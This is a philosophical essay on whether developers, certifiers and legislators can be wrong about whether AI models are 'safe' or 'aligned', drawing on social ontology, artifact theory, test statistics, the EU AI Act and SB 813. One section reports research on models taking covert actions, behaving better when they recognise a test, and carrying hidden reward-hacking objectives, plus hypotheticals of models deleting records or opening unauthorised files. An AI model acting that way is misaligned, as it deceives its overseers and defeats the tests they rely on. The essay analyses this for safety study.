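The incompatibility argument defeats these accounts only if making a kind gives people infallible knowledge of what belongs to it. Neither account seems to need that assumption. A group's rule can determine who is king even if no one knows who he is, as in the sword in the stone case. Brännmark's starting point even counts against infallible knowledge, since people who can offer only a few examples of institutions are unlikely to know where the boundaries are. Franda, who infers from vague boundaries that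 people construct social kinds, could give the same answer.

Thomasson's view is even easier to defend against the argument. EP1 guarantees that if the islanders accept being whole as sufficient for being money, then whatever is whole is money. Shell 400 is not a counterexample, because to the extent that it is unclear whether the shell is whole, it is also unclear whether it meets the condition, and EP1 doesn't require anyone to know. However "whole" is made precise, the shells that count as whole also count as money. The argument would refute the much stronger view that the islanders can always tell which shells are money, but Thomasson rejects that view.

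But vagueness does make her protection less useful. Suppose some islanders take slightly chipped shells and others refuse them. Collective acceptance requires most of the group, but it may be unclear whether a seller who takes chipped shells only from her cousins accepts the rule. It is then unclear whether the group accepts chipped shells. EP1 remains true because it is conditional on the group's acceptance, but the islanders can't use it to find out whether a chipped shell is money. If Brännmark is right about how people think, the condition they accept may often be no more definite than "things like these".

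Ásta can also avoid the incompatibility, but with a different drawback. When an umpire rules on every pitch, there are hardly any borderline strikes, because even a pitch on the edge of the zone is a strike once he calls it one. (Some vagueness remains, for instance if he half raises his arm and then lowers it.) Her view therefore suits kinds such as permanent resident, where officials rule on each case, but it doesn't help with wars. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a long border skirmish is a war, so it may be a borderline case, and if it isn't, everyone may still be wrong about it.

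A certificate falls between these, because a reviewer must mark every answer as harmful or harmless, including answers that have no correct verdict under the scheme. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which five are borderline and none are clearly harmful, and reviewers independently mark each borderline answer harmless nine times out of ten. The model's chance of passing is 0.9 to the power of 5, or about 59%. If it fails, its developer cannot show that the reviewer misread anything, and can only ask for another reviewer or a more precise definition of "harmful".

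## What developers can and cannot know about the models they make

A developer whose model has failed the certification test might object that its engineers know what the model is because they built it, so reviewers are the wrong people to ask. This claim to authority doesn't depend on collective acceptance. A potter can make a cup without anyone else accepting a rule about cups, and Epstein quotes a later article in which Thomasson observes that a solitary human could create a knife, though not a government or money.

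### What a maker has to have in mind

Thomasson gives artifacts their own dependence principle. Following the philosopher Risto Hilpinen, she counts something as an artifact only if somebody intentionally made it under some description. Sawdust is not an artifact in this sense, and neither is a path worn by people who only wanted to cross a field.

A maker also needs a substantive concept of what she is making. Thomasson imagines someone who says she is making "a whitzool". If the maker seriously explains a whitzool only as "one of these", we would doubt that she is making any kind of thing. She must have some idea of which features count towards being a whitzool. These "K-relevant" features may concern function, structure, appearance or history, and need not amount to a strict definition.

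Some artifactual kinds are strict, meaning that all their makers work to the same concept. Thomasson's examples include double-breasted waistcoats and Peking duck. For these she proposes Dependence Principle 3.1:

DP3.1: □∀x [Kx ↔ x is the product of a largely successful intention that Kx]

Someone has the required intention if and only if she has a substantive concept of Ks that matches the concept of earlier makers (if there were any), and intends to realise her concept by giving the thing K-relevant features.

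Everyday kinds are looser. Keys used to be pieces of cut metal and now include plastic hotel cards, so today's makers can't be working to exactly the same concept as the first locksmiths. Dependence Principle 3.2 therefore states only a necessary condition:

DP3.2: □∀x [Kx → x is the product of a largely successful intention that Kx]

Under DP3.2, the maker's concept need only *largely* match that of some group of earlier makers. The principle doesn't determine where one kind ends and another begins. For example, knickers descend from the men's knee breeches of the 1850s, but DP3.2 doesn't settle whether the two are the same kind of garment.

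### Clay on the wall and pencils from space

Suppose a potter intends to make a cup, which she thinks of as a flared hollow cylinder with a base, capable of holding liquid. If the wheel flings wet clay all over the walls, she has not made a cup. If the result has roughly the right shape but a gap in its base, Thomasson thinks the potter may have made a deformed cup. Her intention has to largely succeed, but not in every respect.

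If K is a strict kind, the makers of Ks can't be massively wrong about what Ks are like. By DP3.1, every K is the product of a largely successful intention to make a K, so it has most of the features in its maker's concept of a K. Other makers have the same concept, so every K largely fits the concept they share.

The argument assumes that *a* is a K, which the potter doesn't know if she hasn't looked at the wheel. She can know what she meant to make and still be wrong about what she made. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, explains Thomasson's view by comparing the inventor of a new kind to a parent naming a child. The parent can't be wrong about the child's name, but naming her daughter Grace gives her no special authority on whether the girl is graceful.

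The philosopher James Nelson imagines that pencils are really devices aliens use to monitor us, and that the aliens have created the illusion that we make pencils and write with them. He thinks this shows that everybody could be wrong about the nature of pencils. Thomasson replies that there are no pencils in Nelson's story. The people who believe they manufacture pencils have made nothing, while the aliens intended to make monitoring devices and know what those are. So people can be wrong about whether they have made anything, even though makers can't be wrong about their own concept of what they make.

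This is a fair defence of DP3.1, but it also shows how little the principle guarantees, since everyone could be wrong about every pencil-shaped object in a drawer without violating it.

The word "largely" weakens the protection further. A developer's concept of a medical assistant might have ten features, and its model might have all of them except never inventing a dosage. By DP3.1 the model may still be a medical assistant, just as the leaking vessel is a cup. The engineers would then be mostly right about what they have made, but their one mistake could kill someone.

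### Users, copies and amulets

Several philosophers deny that makers have even this much authority. *Produced to Use* attributes to Hilary Kornblith the view that functions are the essences of artifacts. In an example quoted by Koslicki, Kornblith supposes that the first person to make carabiners, the metal clips that climbers use, had a different purpose in mind from everyone who has used them since. In that case, the users' purpose is arguably what makes them carabiners. Kornblith adds that the maker can't settle the matter by pointing out that he made the first ones, because the word belongs to a public language. Engineers make the same appeal when they say they know what their model is because they built it.

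Other critics explain artifacts by their history instead of their makers' intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* describes Crawford Elder's theory of "copied kinds", each of which has a characteristic shape, a function and a usual placement. People copy floor lamps because earlier lamps lit rooms well, much as cats inherit whiskers because whiskers helped earlier cats get around in the dark. This history of copying shapes what a lamp-maker does, largely independently of her will. Elder admits that neckties don't seem to qualify, because they have no such function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, calls the idea that functions depend on makers' intentions "fatally flawed" and adopts a historical account based on the work of Ruth Millikan.

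Millikan allows a maker's intentions to give a thing a function. A thing has a *direct* proper function if its ancestors were copied for a certain effect, as can openers are for opening cans. It has a *derived* proper function if it comes from something whose own function is to produce it for a purpose, such as a human intention. So the first can opener is supposed to open cans even if it can't. Beth Preston accepts direct functions but rejects derived ones. She adds system functions, which depend on what a thing can currently do as part of a larger system. On her view, the first can opener has no function if it can't open cans.

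Thomasson has good answers to the simpler functional theories. If actual capacities determined the kind, a broken screwdriver wouldn't be a screwdriver, and a metal snow-coaster shaped like a wok would be a wok. Intended function does better, but someone can build a boat purely for show and hope it never touches water. The psychologist Paul Bloom proposes that a knife is something successfully made to be of the same kind as existing knives. Thomasson objects that there had to be a first knife, and that separate cultures invented knives independently. The first knife is also a difficulty for Elder's theory, since nobody copied it from anything.

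Her answers don't resolve the carabiner case, though. Koslicki discusses a similar case in which Alexander Graham Bell intends the telephone as an aid for people with impaired hearing, but later users use it to talk over long distances. Simon Evnine, who also bases artifact kinds on makers' intentions, replies that the later users created a second kind of device by deliberately using the first against its established purpose. This reply preserves the principle by counting those users as makers. But Bell would then be an authority only on the hearing aid he intended, and not on the telephones in people's homes.

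In Koslicki's main example, someone invents amulets to ward off evil spirits, and for generations people make and wear them for that purpose. The makers and users are all mistaken, because there are no evil spirits. Koslicki suggests that the amulets might more properly be classed as jewellery, whatever anybody thinks they are. Preston would say that they have a "phantom function", because the way people use and reproduce them would make sense only if they warded off spirits. A defender of Thomasson might say that there is no need to choose between these views, since Thomasson can allow that a maker's attempt failed. All of them agree that wearing an amulet doesn't protect anyone from spirits.

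### Is an aligned model a kind of artifact?

AI researchers call a model aligned, roughly, if it reliably does what its developers want. Developers may choose what they want the model to do, but their choice does not ensure that the model does it.

Thomasson restricts her principles to terms that necessarily apply only to artifacts, considered as intended products. "Seven-inch aluminium cylinder" is not such a term, because even if every such cylinder came from a factory, the description doesn't require anyone to have intended it. "Seconds", meaning faulty goods, doesn't qualify either. It applies only to things people have made, but it picks them out by a feature their makers didn't intend.

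"Aligned" looks more like "seven-inch". Suppose engineers want a cautious model and have so far trained it only to predict the next word in medical textbooks, but they discover that it is already as cautious as they want. The model would be aligned in that respect by luck. "Misaligned model" resembles "seconds". "Chatbot" may well name an artifactual kind, but being aligned is then an extra feature that developers want their chatbots to have, like the curved sides a designer wants on a particular toaster. Neither DP3.1 nor DP3.2 protects beliefs about such features.

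A developer could insist on using "aligned model" for a strict artifactual kind, whose members must result from an intention to align them. By DP3.1, every aligned model would then largely fit the developer's concept. If that concept includes honesty, the engineers can't be wholly wrong in thinking that aligned models are honest. But if the training failed, they have not made an aligned model, just as a potter whose clay ends up on her walls has not made a cup.

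This use of the term has two further drawbacks. First, strict kinds need a shared concept, but one firm may think of alignment mainly as obedience to users and another mainly as refusal of dangerous requests. If the kind is loose instead, only DP3.2 applies, and even a largely successful intention doesn't guarantee that the product is aligned. Second, "largely successful" is the wrong standard. A model that follows its instructions for 99 days and deletes a hospital's records on the hundredth has largely realised its makers' concept. Under DP3.1 it might count as a slightly deformed aligned model, which is not what people hoping for alignment want.

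The rival theories give developers no more authority. Epstein argues that some artifact kinds may depend only on causal role, as the biological kind *swimmer* does. Anything that swims is a swimmer, whatever its origin. If "aligned" is such a kind, engineers must examine what their model does to find out whether it is aligned. Millikan's theory would identify what the model is *supposed* to do, but not whether it does it, since even a broken can opener is supposed to open cans. If firms kept copying a model because its developer and all its customers wrongly believed it was aligned, its alignment would be a phantom function.

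### Features that come from training

Developers write a procedure that runs a model on many examples and scores its outputs. The procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, so nobody chooses the parameters individually.

This doesn't stop developers from being makers. Thomasson counts people who design manufacturing machinery as makers, and even customers who order goods under a specific enough description. She does say that intended features should result directly from the maker's creative activity, and one might doubt whether trained features do. But a glaze is still the potter's even though the kiln arranges its crystals.

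Makers learn less about a thing by training it than by building it directly. A carpenter who has measured and sawn a table leg to 70 centimetres has good reason to believe it is that long, but an engineer who has rewarded a model for honest answers has much weaker reason to believe it is honest, because other dispositions can earn the same rewards. Suppose graders score 10,000 answers. In 9,800 cases the honest answer is also the one that pleases the grader, so the scores can't separate honesty from a tendency to please. In the remaining 200 the two conflict, and the graders prefer the pleasing answer 120 times. The scores then slightly favour flattery, even though the engineers intended honesty and may have run the procedure without error.

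The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel thinks that something similar is true of everything people build. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes that building requires "black boxes all the way down", because builders always rely on processes that they neither designed nor fully understand. This leaves a gap between what they intend and what results. If he is right, trained models differ from cups only in degree, but the difference matters because a potter can mostly check whether a cup turned out as intended by filling it with water, while a developer has to test a model on some requests and infer how it will respond to others.

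### What developers found when they tested

That inference is harder if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an experiment on this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's models to reason about written rules against deception before acting, then measured how often the models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

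The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be undergoing an evaluation. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more frequent when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement, which would otherwise look like a largely successful intention.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a model recognises 80% of tests as tests, and acts covertly in 0.1% of those and 1.6% of the others. Overall, it acts covertly in 0.4% of tests. In actual use, if it never mistakes real use for a test, the rate would be 1.6%, four times as high. The engineers would have measured the rate in testing correctly but would be wrong about how the model behaves for their customers. The experiment shows that a developer can train for a feature, see the measurements improve, and not know how far the feature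 itself has improved. It doesn't establish that the real gap is as large as in this example, or that it persists in later models.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a model an objective and tested whether other people could find it. The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers first taught the model about a set of such errors and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective. The fourth could only query the model and had no access to its parameters or training data.

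The makers had an advantage because they had chosen the objective and so knew what to look for. But even they had to run further tests to confirm that the model had acquired the general objective and not just the particular habits they had rewarded. It is encouraging that three of the four teams succeeded, but their results on one model can't tell us how often auditors would find an objective that nobody had planted. More recent work has extended the method, and *AuditBench* (2026) evaluates auditing techniques on a range of models with hidden behaviours.

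Testing can also overturn a developer's plans. A firm might train a model to open only the files its users have authorised, then find in the last round of internal tests before release that the model repeatedly opens others. The engineers learn that they have partly failed, as a potter does when she pours water into her cup and sees it leak. They find the fault before any customer does, but they find it by testing, and their authority as makers would not have revealed it.

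A developer can decide what "low risk" means on its own scale, but it needs evidence to know whether a particular model meets that definition. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not negligible. It based this partly on moderate confidence that the model had no consistent dangerous goals, and partly on the view that the model could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. Anthropic could be wrong about either, and outside investigators with the same access to the model could show that it was.

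## What stipulating that a system is "safe" or "aligned" settles

If a developer can decide what "low risk" means, perhaps a regulator or a whole society can decide which models are safe. The usual definitions of safety give this idea some support. In *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), William Lowrance held that a thing is safe if people judge its risks acceptable. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, given the current values of their society. No laboratory could discover that level before people accepted it. In this sense a kitchen knife and a cancer drug can both be safe, although the drug is far more dangerous, because people accept more risk from something that may save their lives.

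There is a similar argument about "aligned". Developers often write a specification of how a model should behave, and may call the model aligned if it conforms. They can't have been wrong about the specification in the way people could be wrong about gold, because the specification didn't exist until they wrote it.

So both words refer to a standard that somebody sets, and this is the best case for giving regulators and developers some protection from error. But Lowrance's definition leaves unclear whether people must accept the actual risk or only the risk they believe exists. Suppose patients accept a medical model because they believe it gives one harmful answer in a million, when it actually gives one in 1,000, a rate they would reject if they knew. If accepting the imagined risk were enough, a developer could make a dangerous model safe by hiding its accidents. Lowrance treated measuring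 a risk as a scientific task and judging its acceptability as a matter of values, so he presumably meant that people must accept the actual risk.

### The level people set and the risk they find

Let r(x) be the risk that model x poses in actual use, and t the greatest risk that the group tolerates. Then:

x is safe ↔ r(x) ≤ t

The group sets t, but it can't set r(x) by accepting anything. "Safe" is therefore like the category of stones that weigh between three and four kilograms. People choose the limits, but their choice doesn't affect what any stone weighs.

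The division is a little less neat than the formula suggests, because risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and people have to decide how to compare different harms. Suppose the committee that runs the certification scheme counts a death as 100 points and a hospital stay as 5, and tolerates 500 points in 10 million uses. A model that causes one death and 100 hospital stays in that many uses scores 600, so it isn't safe. If the committee counts a hospital stay as only 1 point, the same model scores 200 and is safe, although it causes the same harm. So a group can set these weights as well as t, but not how often the model's answers kill people or put them in hospital, or how ill those people become.

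Acceptance can still change these frequencies by changing what people do, and the change may be for the worse. If doctors check every answer and catch 90 out of 100 harmful ones, 10 reach patients. If the doctors then check less carefully because they believe the certified model is safe, and catch only 50, five times as many harmful answers reach patients.

Setting t also leaves a group open to moral criticism. In the certification scheme, the committee chooses the level and developers profit from a lenient one, but patients bear the risk. Patients could complain that the level is unjust even if they know what it is and agree that the committee had the authority to set it. People can also tolerate risks that no one should have to tolerate, as when a poor district accepts a risky model because it has no doctor. EP1 doesn't help the committee answer either criticism, since it concerns which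 conditions are sufficient for belonging to a kind, not whether people ought to have adopted them.

For "aligned", let S be the developer's specification:

x is aligned with S ↔ x's behaviour conforms to S

The developer writes S but has to find out whether the model conforms to it and whether conforming prevents harm. Suppose S forbids the model to recommend more than the maximum dose on a medicine's packet. The model could follow this rule and still tell a patient to take the maximum dose of each of two cold remedies that contain the same drug. The developer would be right about what S requires and right that the model conforms to it, but the patient would take an overdose. A model aligned with S is therefore safe only if S rules out enough harm.

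### From the certificate to the patient

A hospital pharmacist who looks at a certificate wants to know what the model will do to patients. EP1 guarantees this:

(1) ∀x (x meets the pass conditions → x is certified safe)

But what she needs is this:

(2) ∀x (x is certified safe → x is safe)

The pharmacist already has the certificate and wants to infer something from it, but the inference in (1) only leads to the certificate. She can't rely on EP1 either, because Thomasson protects only conditions accepted as *sufficient*, and sentence (2) makes being safe a *necessary* condition for being certified safe. Even if everyone in the country accepted (2), it would have the same standing as the cowry islanders' belief that nothing is money unless the sea god made it. Users who want a completely harmless model need an even stronger premise than (2), which EP1 doesn't protect either.

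The pharmacist can get part of the way. If the scheme has only one set of pass conditions and voids mistaken certificates from the start, she can infer from a valid certificate that the model gave 1,000 harmless answers. To get from there to safety, she needs a third sentence:

(3) ∀x (x meets the pass conditions → x is safe)

The stipulation that any system meeting the pass conditions is "safe" has the right form for EP1, because it presents those conditions as sufficient. But EP1 doesn't make the stipulation true, even if everyone accepts it, because DP1 doesn't hold for "safe". A model can meet conditions that everyone in a country accepts and still be dangerous.

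The scheme could guarantee (2) by adding a third pass condition, that the model *is* safe. Every certified model would then be safe, because an unsafe one would not be certified whatever the report said. But the signed report would no longer show whether a model was certified. The pharmacist would be sure that certified models are safe but unsure whether hers is certified, so she would be no better placed to decide whether to use it.

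### Could a community redefine "safe"?

A defender of creator authority might say that people can use words as they like. If they agree that "safe" means "gave no harmful output in 1,000 test requests and has a signed report", then sentences (2) and (3) are true by definition, and nobody can discover that a model that meets both conditions isn't safe.

People are free to redefine "safe", but, like those who call yellow things money in Mason's example, they would be using an old name for a different kind. Hospitals, insurers and patients have used the word to decide how much checking to do, what premium to charge and whether to follow a model's advice. Those decisions made sense because "safe" meant that the risk was low, which it doesn't mean under the new definition. Either people stop relying on the word and find another for low risk, or they keep relying on it and repeat the mistake of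 treating a system as low-risk when it may not be.

The defender could reply that "safe" has always depended partly on a social decision, so the community is only extending a power it already has. This is a better reply, because changing the tolerated level of risk, t, does change which models are safe. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer in 1,000 and the public used to tolerate one in 10,000. After learning how many illnesses the model detects, people decide to accept one in 1,000. The model is now safe, although nothing about it has changed. But people still have to measure the model's risk to know that it is within the new limit.

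The defender's cleverest option is to set the level by reference to the test itself:

t = the highest r(y) of any model y that meets the pass conditions

No passing model can be riskier than the riskiest one, so every passing model is safe. This guarantees that sentence (3) is true, and "safe" still refers to risk. But nobody knows what t is. If a far more dangerous model happens to pass next month, t rises to match its risk, and every passing model is still safe. People can agree to such a rule, but they would be accepting a level of risk without knowing how high it is, and it is hard to see this as a judgement that any particular risk is tolerable.

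Developers can do something similar with a specification. If a model deletes a hospital's records one day in a hundred, its developer could add a clause permitting this. The model would then conform to the revised specification, but the hospital would still lose its records.

One way to tell whether people have redefined "safe" is to ask what they would say after an accident. Suppose a model passes its test, receives a signed report, and then injures 500 patients. If people said "It was safe, but we no longer want safe models", they would have been using the new definition, whereas "We were wrong to think it was safe" would mean they had been trying to describe the model. The second reaction seems much more likely, even from the people who wrote the pass conditions.

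### What 1,000 clean answers show

How far can a clean test support (3)? Suppose the 1,000 test requests are independent and are a fair sample of what users will ask. Statisticians usually look for the rate of harmful output, p, at which a model would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

This gives a 95% upper bound of about 3 harmful outputs in 1,000, or 30,000 in 10 million uses. The model may well produce far fewer, and perhaps none. But the test doesn't rule out 30,000 at the usual level of confidence. (The bound doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is lower. To work that out, one would also need to know how common different rates were among the models that developers submit.)

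Larger tests lower the bound roughly in proportion:

| Clean test requests | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful outputs in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Now suppose the public tolerates at most one harmful output in a million uses. The committee has the right to set that limit and to make 1,000 clean answers sufficient for a certificate, but a test of that length hardly distinguishes a model at the limit from a much worse one. A model exactly at the limit passes about 99.9% of the time, and a model with a rate 100 times as high, or one in 10,000, still passes about 90% of the time. To bring the upper bound on the rate down to the limit, the body would need about three million clean answers, and the committee cannot reduce that number by voting.

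The calculation also depends on assumptions that the certificate doesn't guarantee. If the 1,000 requests are only rewordings of 50 questions, and the model responds the same way to every version of a question, the test is only as informative as one with 50 requests. The upper bound is then nearly 6%, or about 580,000 harmful outputs in 10 million uses. The scheme's pass conditions also don't limit how many times a developer may try. A model with a rate of 3 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of passing any one test, but about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tests with new requests each time.

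Most importantly, the tests have to resemble actual use. Suppose all the test requests are in English, but a fifth of the hospitals' requests are in other languages. The model never gives a harmful answer in English but gives one 1 time in 50 in the other languages. It is certain to pass, and it will then give 40,000 harmful answers in 10 million uses, which is more than the upper bound. The statistician's arithmetic is correct, but her bound applies only to requests like the ones in the test. The bound would also fail for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

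### The EU AI Act

Legislators face the same choice between treating a certificate as final and still being able to call the certified model dangerous. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts its binding rules with the guidelines and recommendations that regulators elsewhere mostly issued.

The Act's most detailed requirements, those for "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. These dates come from an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the "Digital Omnibus on AI", which entered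 into force on 27 July 2026. According to one of its recitals, there have been delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national systems for assessing conformity.

Under Article 40, if a high-risk system complies with harmonised standards, meaning European standards that the Official Journal of the EU lists for this purpose, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements those standards cover. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. This gives a developer an advantage in a dispute, but a system can still comply with the standards and fail to meet the requirements. If complying were by definition the same as meeting the requirements, authorities could never disprove the conformity of a system that complied.

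Legislators can go further and say that a system is *deemed* to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, contains an example. If a high-risk system also falls under a separate EU regulation on the cybersecurity of digital products, and meets certain conditions in it, the system "shall be deemed to comply" with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This is much closer to a rule of the form "X counts as Y". If lawyers read "deemed" in its usual sense, nobody can show that a system which meets those conditions fails the Act's cybersecurity requirements, though a hacker can still show that it isn't secure.

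The European Commission's *Article 44*, as the text stood in May 2026, covers certificates issued by notified bodies, which are organisations that national authorities have approved to assess products. A certificate lasts at most four years for systems under Annex III and five for those under Annex I, though the body can extend it after a new assessment. If the body finds that a system "no longer meets" the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem in time. This resembles treating a certificate as valid until somebody withdraws it, but "no longer" suggests that the system once complied. The article doesn't specify whether a certificate that rested on a misread test was void from the start.

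The European Commission's *Article 82*, titled "Compliant AI systems which present a risk", contains the sharpest distinction between compliance and safety. Under it, a national market surveillance authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. The authority must then require the company responsible to remove the risk, and the company must correct every such system it has made available on the EU market. The drafters evidently expected that there could be errors about the rule.

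The law's concept of "presenting a risk" also combines a standard that people set with a fact they have to find out. Article 79 of the Act takes the term from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, where it covers products that could cause harm beyond what people consider reasonable and acceptable in normal or foreseeable use. People's attitudes determine how much harm is acceptable, but not how much harm the product could cause.

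A company must act on an authority's finding under Article 82 whether or not the finding is correct. But the authority must inform the European Commission, which consults the company and the member states and decides whether the national measure was justified. That review would make little sense if the authority could not be wrong about the danger. It therefore counts against the sceptical view that the finding is only one more official verdict, making a system "risky" just as another body's verdict makes it "compliant". The Commission could also be wrong about the danger, in which case its decision would be final in Hart's sense but mistaken.

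Under Article 44, a notified body withdraws a certificate because a system fails the requirements, but Article 82 applies to systems that meet them. On the wording of these two articles, a system could therefore keep its certificate while its provider is under an order to make it less dangerous, which is odd only if one expects the certificate to mean that the system is safe.

The Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have a similar structure, but their label indicates danger. They have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under *Article 51*, a model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that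 its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Authorities presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation.

The threshold of 10^25 operations creates a presumption rather than marking the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, a model above the threshold "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks" and therefore should not have the classification. That argument would be pointless if presenting a systemic risk just meant having the classification.

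The provider has to prove its case, however, and if it can't, the law treats the model as one with systemic risk. A harmless model might therefore receive the classification because its provider lacked the evidence to prove it harmless. If the Commission has designated a model on its own initiative, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must then offer new reasons. In the meantime the model keeps the status, and the provider has the duties that go with it, whether or not the model poses the risk.

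The threshold can also miss dangerous models. Suppose a better training method halves the computation needed for a given capability. A developer could then match a model that took 1.6 × 10^25 operations with one that took 0.8 × 10^25, and the presumption would not apply to the second model. The Commission could still designate it. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements, so the law recognizes that the stipulated number can be badly chosen.

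### California's SB 813

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The bill concerns "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) and might look like an attempt to create certificates of AI safety. In a press release, the office of its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

The enacted text, as reproduced by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026), creates a status for auditors but not for models. An IVO is an AI auditor that the state's Government Operations Agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and designation criteria. An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

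EP1 can apply to "IVO", since an auditor becomes an IVO by being designated as one under accepted rules. But the agency can be wrong about whether an auditor it designates has the expertise. The statute allows for this by requiring the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of conduct that raises doubts about an IVO's competence.

The legal effect of an audit is deliberately small. Developers can release a model in California without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit, and failing to comply with a standard under the statute doesn't by itself make anyone liable. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit in accordance with a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can use the audit as evidence but can't end the case by producing it. Because the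 statute refers to an audit having taken place, not to the model having passed, an unfavourable audit would presumably be relevant too.

It is sensible for a court to treat a clean test as evidence of safety but not as conclusive, because how much the test shows depends partly on how often a bad model would give harmful outputs. Suppose that one model in ten is bad, that bad models give 3 harmful outputs in 1,000, and that the rest give 1 in 100,000. After 1,000 outputs with none harmful, the chance that a model is bad falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If bad models instead give 1 harmful output in 2,000, the chance falls only to about 6%. A court that treated the test as conclusive would ignore this difference, and one that excluded it would lose useful evidence in the first case.

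The statute also disclaims any state recommendation or endorsement of an AI system or model, and it requires the agency to state on its website that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement. A developer could still advertise that a state-designated organisation has audited its model. A patient who inferred from the advertisement that California considers the model safe would be wrong about the law, and she could not learn from it how often the model gives harmful answers.

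## What failed certificates and audits show

The reviewer who missed a poison recipe in the answer to request 612 is invented, but real certifiers have made similar mistakes. They have also certified products that met every condition and still did harm. These cases support Guala if the people involved were wrong about what certified status is. If they were wrong only about particular products or the effects of certification, Thomasson can accept all of these cases.

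### Breast implants with the wrong gel

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained the European CE mark for its silicone breast implants in 2000 through TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, according to the Department of Health's *Poly Implant Prostheses (PIP) breast implants*. PIP was supposed to make the filler from components supplied by NuSil, a Californian firm. In March 2010 French inspectors discovered that it was using an unapproved filler. In *Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) silicone breast implants*, a review of how the British authorities had acted, Howe (2012) reports that PIP used NuSil's components in some implants but also made its own gel from materials that their suppliers had not intended for medical use.

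This was an error about the instance, since TÜV, surgeons and patients believed that the implants contained the approved gel when many did not. EP1 is unaffected, because an implant with the wrong gel doesn't meet the accepted conditions. It is less clear whether such an implant was *certified* before the discovery. Howe's glossary defines the CE mark as signifying that a product "meets the accepted standards of safety". On that definition, the marks on the implants with the wrong gel were false, even though TÜV had issued the certificate behind them.

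PIP knew what it had put in its implants, but that didn't protect anyone else. Clinica's *TÜV "thoroughly deceived" by PIP over breast implant CE mark* reports TÜV's complaint that PIP had deceived TÜV's product testers. The British regulator, the MHRA, had worried about PIP for years because some of its implants seemed to fail early. In 2007 the MHRA told TÜV it was concerned about how PIP handled such incidents, and TÜV reassured it. Howe thinks the MHRA had no reason to reject that reassurance, but notes that the MHRA's data were incomplete and had passed through a fraudulent manufacturer.

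The authorities banned the implants and kept the rule about the gel. The MHRA later found that the implants were rupturing at an accelerated rate (Gaffney, 2012, *MHRA Officials Find Suspect Breast Implant Product Rupturing at Accelerated Rate*). Howe's proposed reforms were mainly about collecting information. One was that the MHRA should look for ways to gather better evidence on the safety of devices, according to the British government's announcement, *Review into PiP implants published*.

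Howe's glossary also mentions Trilucent implants, an older product that failed differently. They contained soya bean oil, and their manufacturer withdrew them in 1999 when it became clear that the oil was producing toxic by-products in women's bodies. An inspector who cut one open to check for soya bean oil would have found it. The mistake was thinking that soya bean oil was a suitable filler, which looks like an error about the rule.

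### An aircraft that complied

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency among its managers and very poor oversight by the FAA. Much of its criticism concerns MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down because of a wrong reading from a single sensor. Boeing had made faulty assumptions about how pilots would respond to it.

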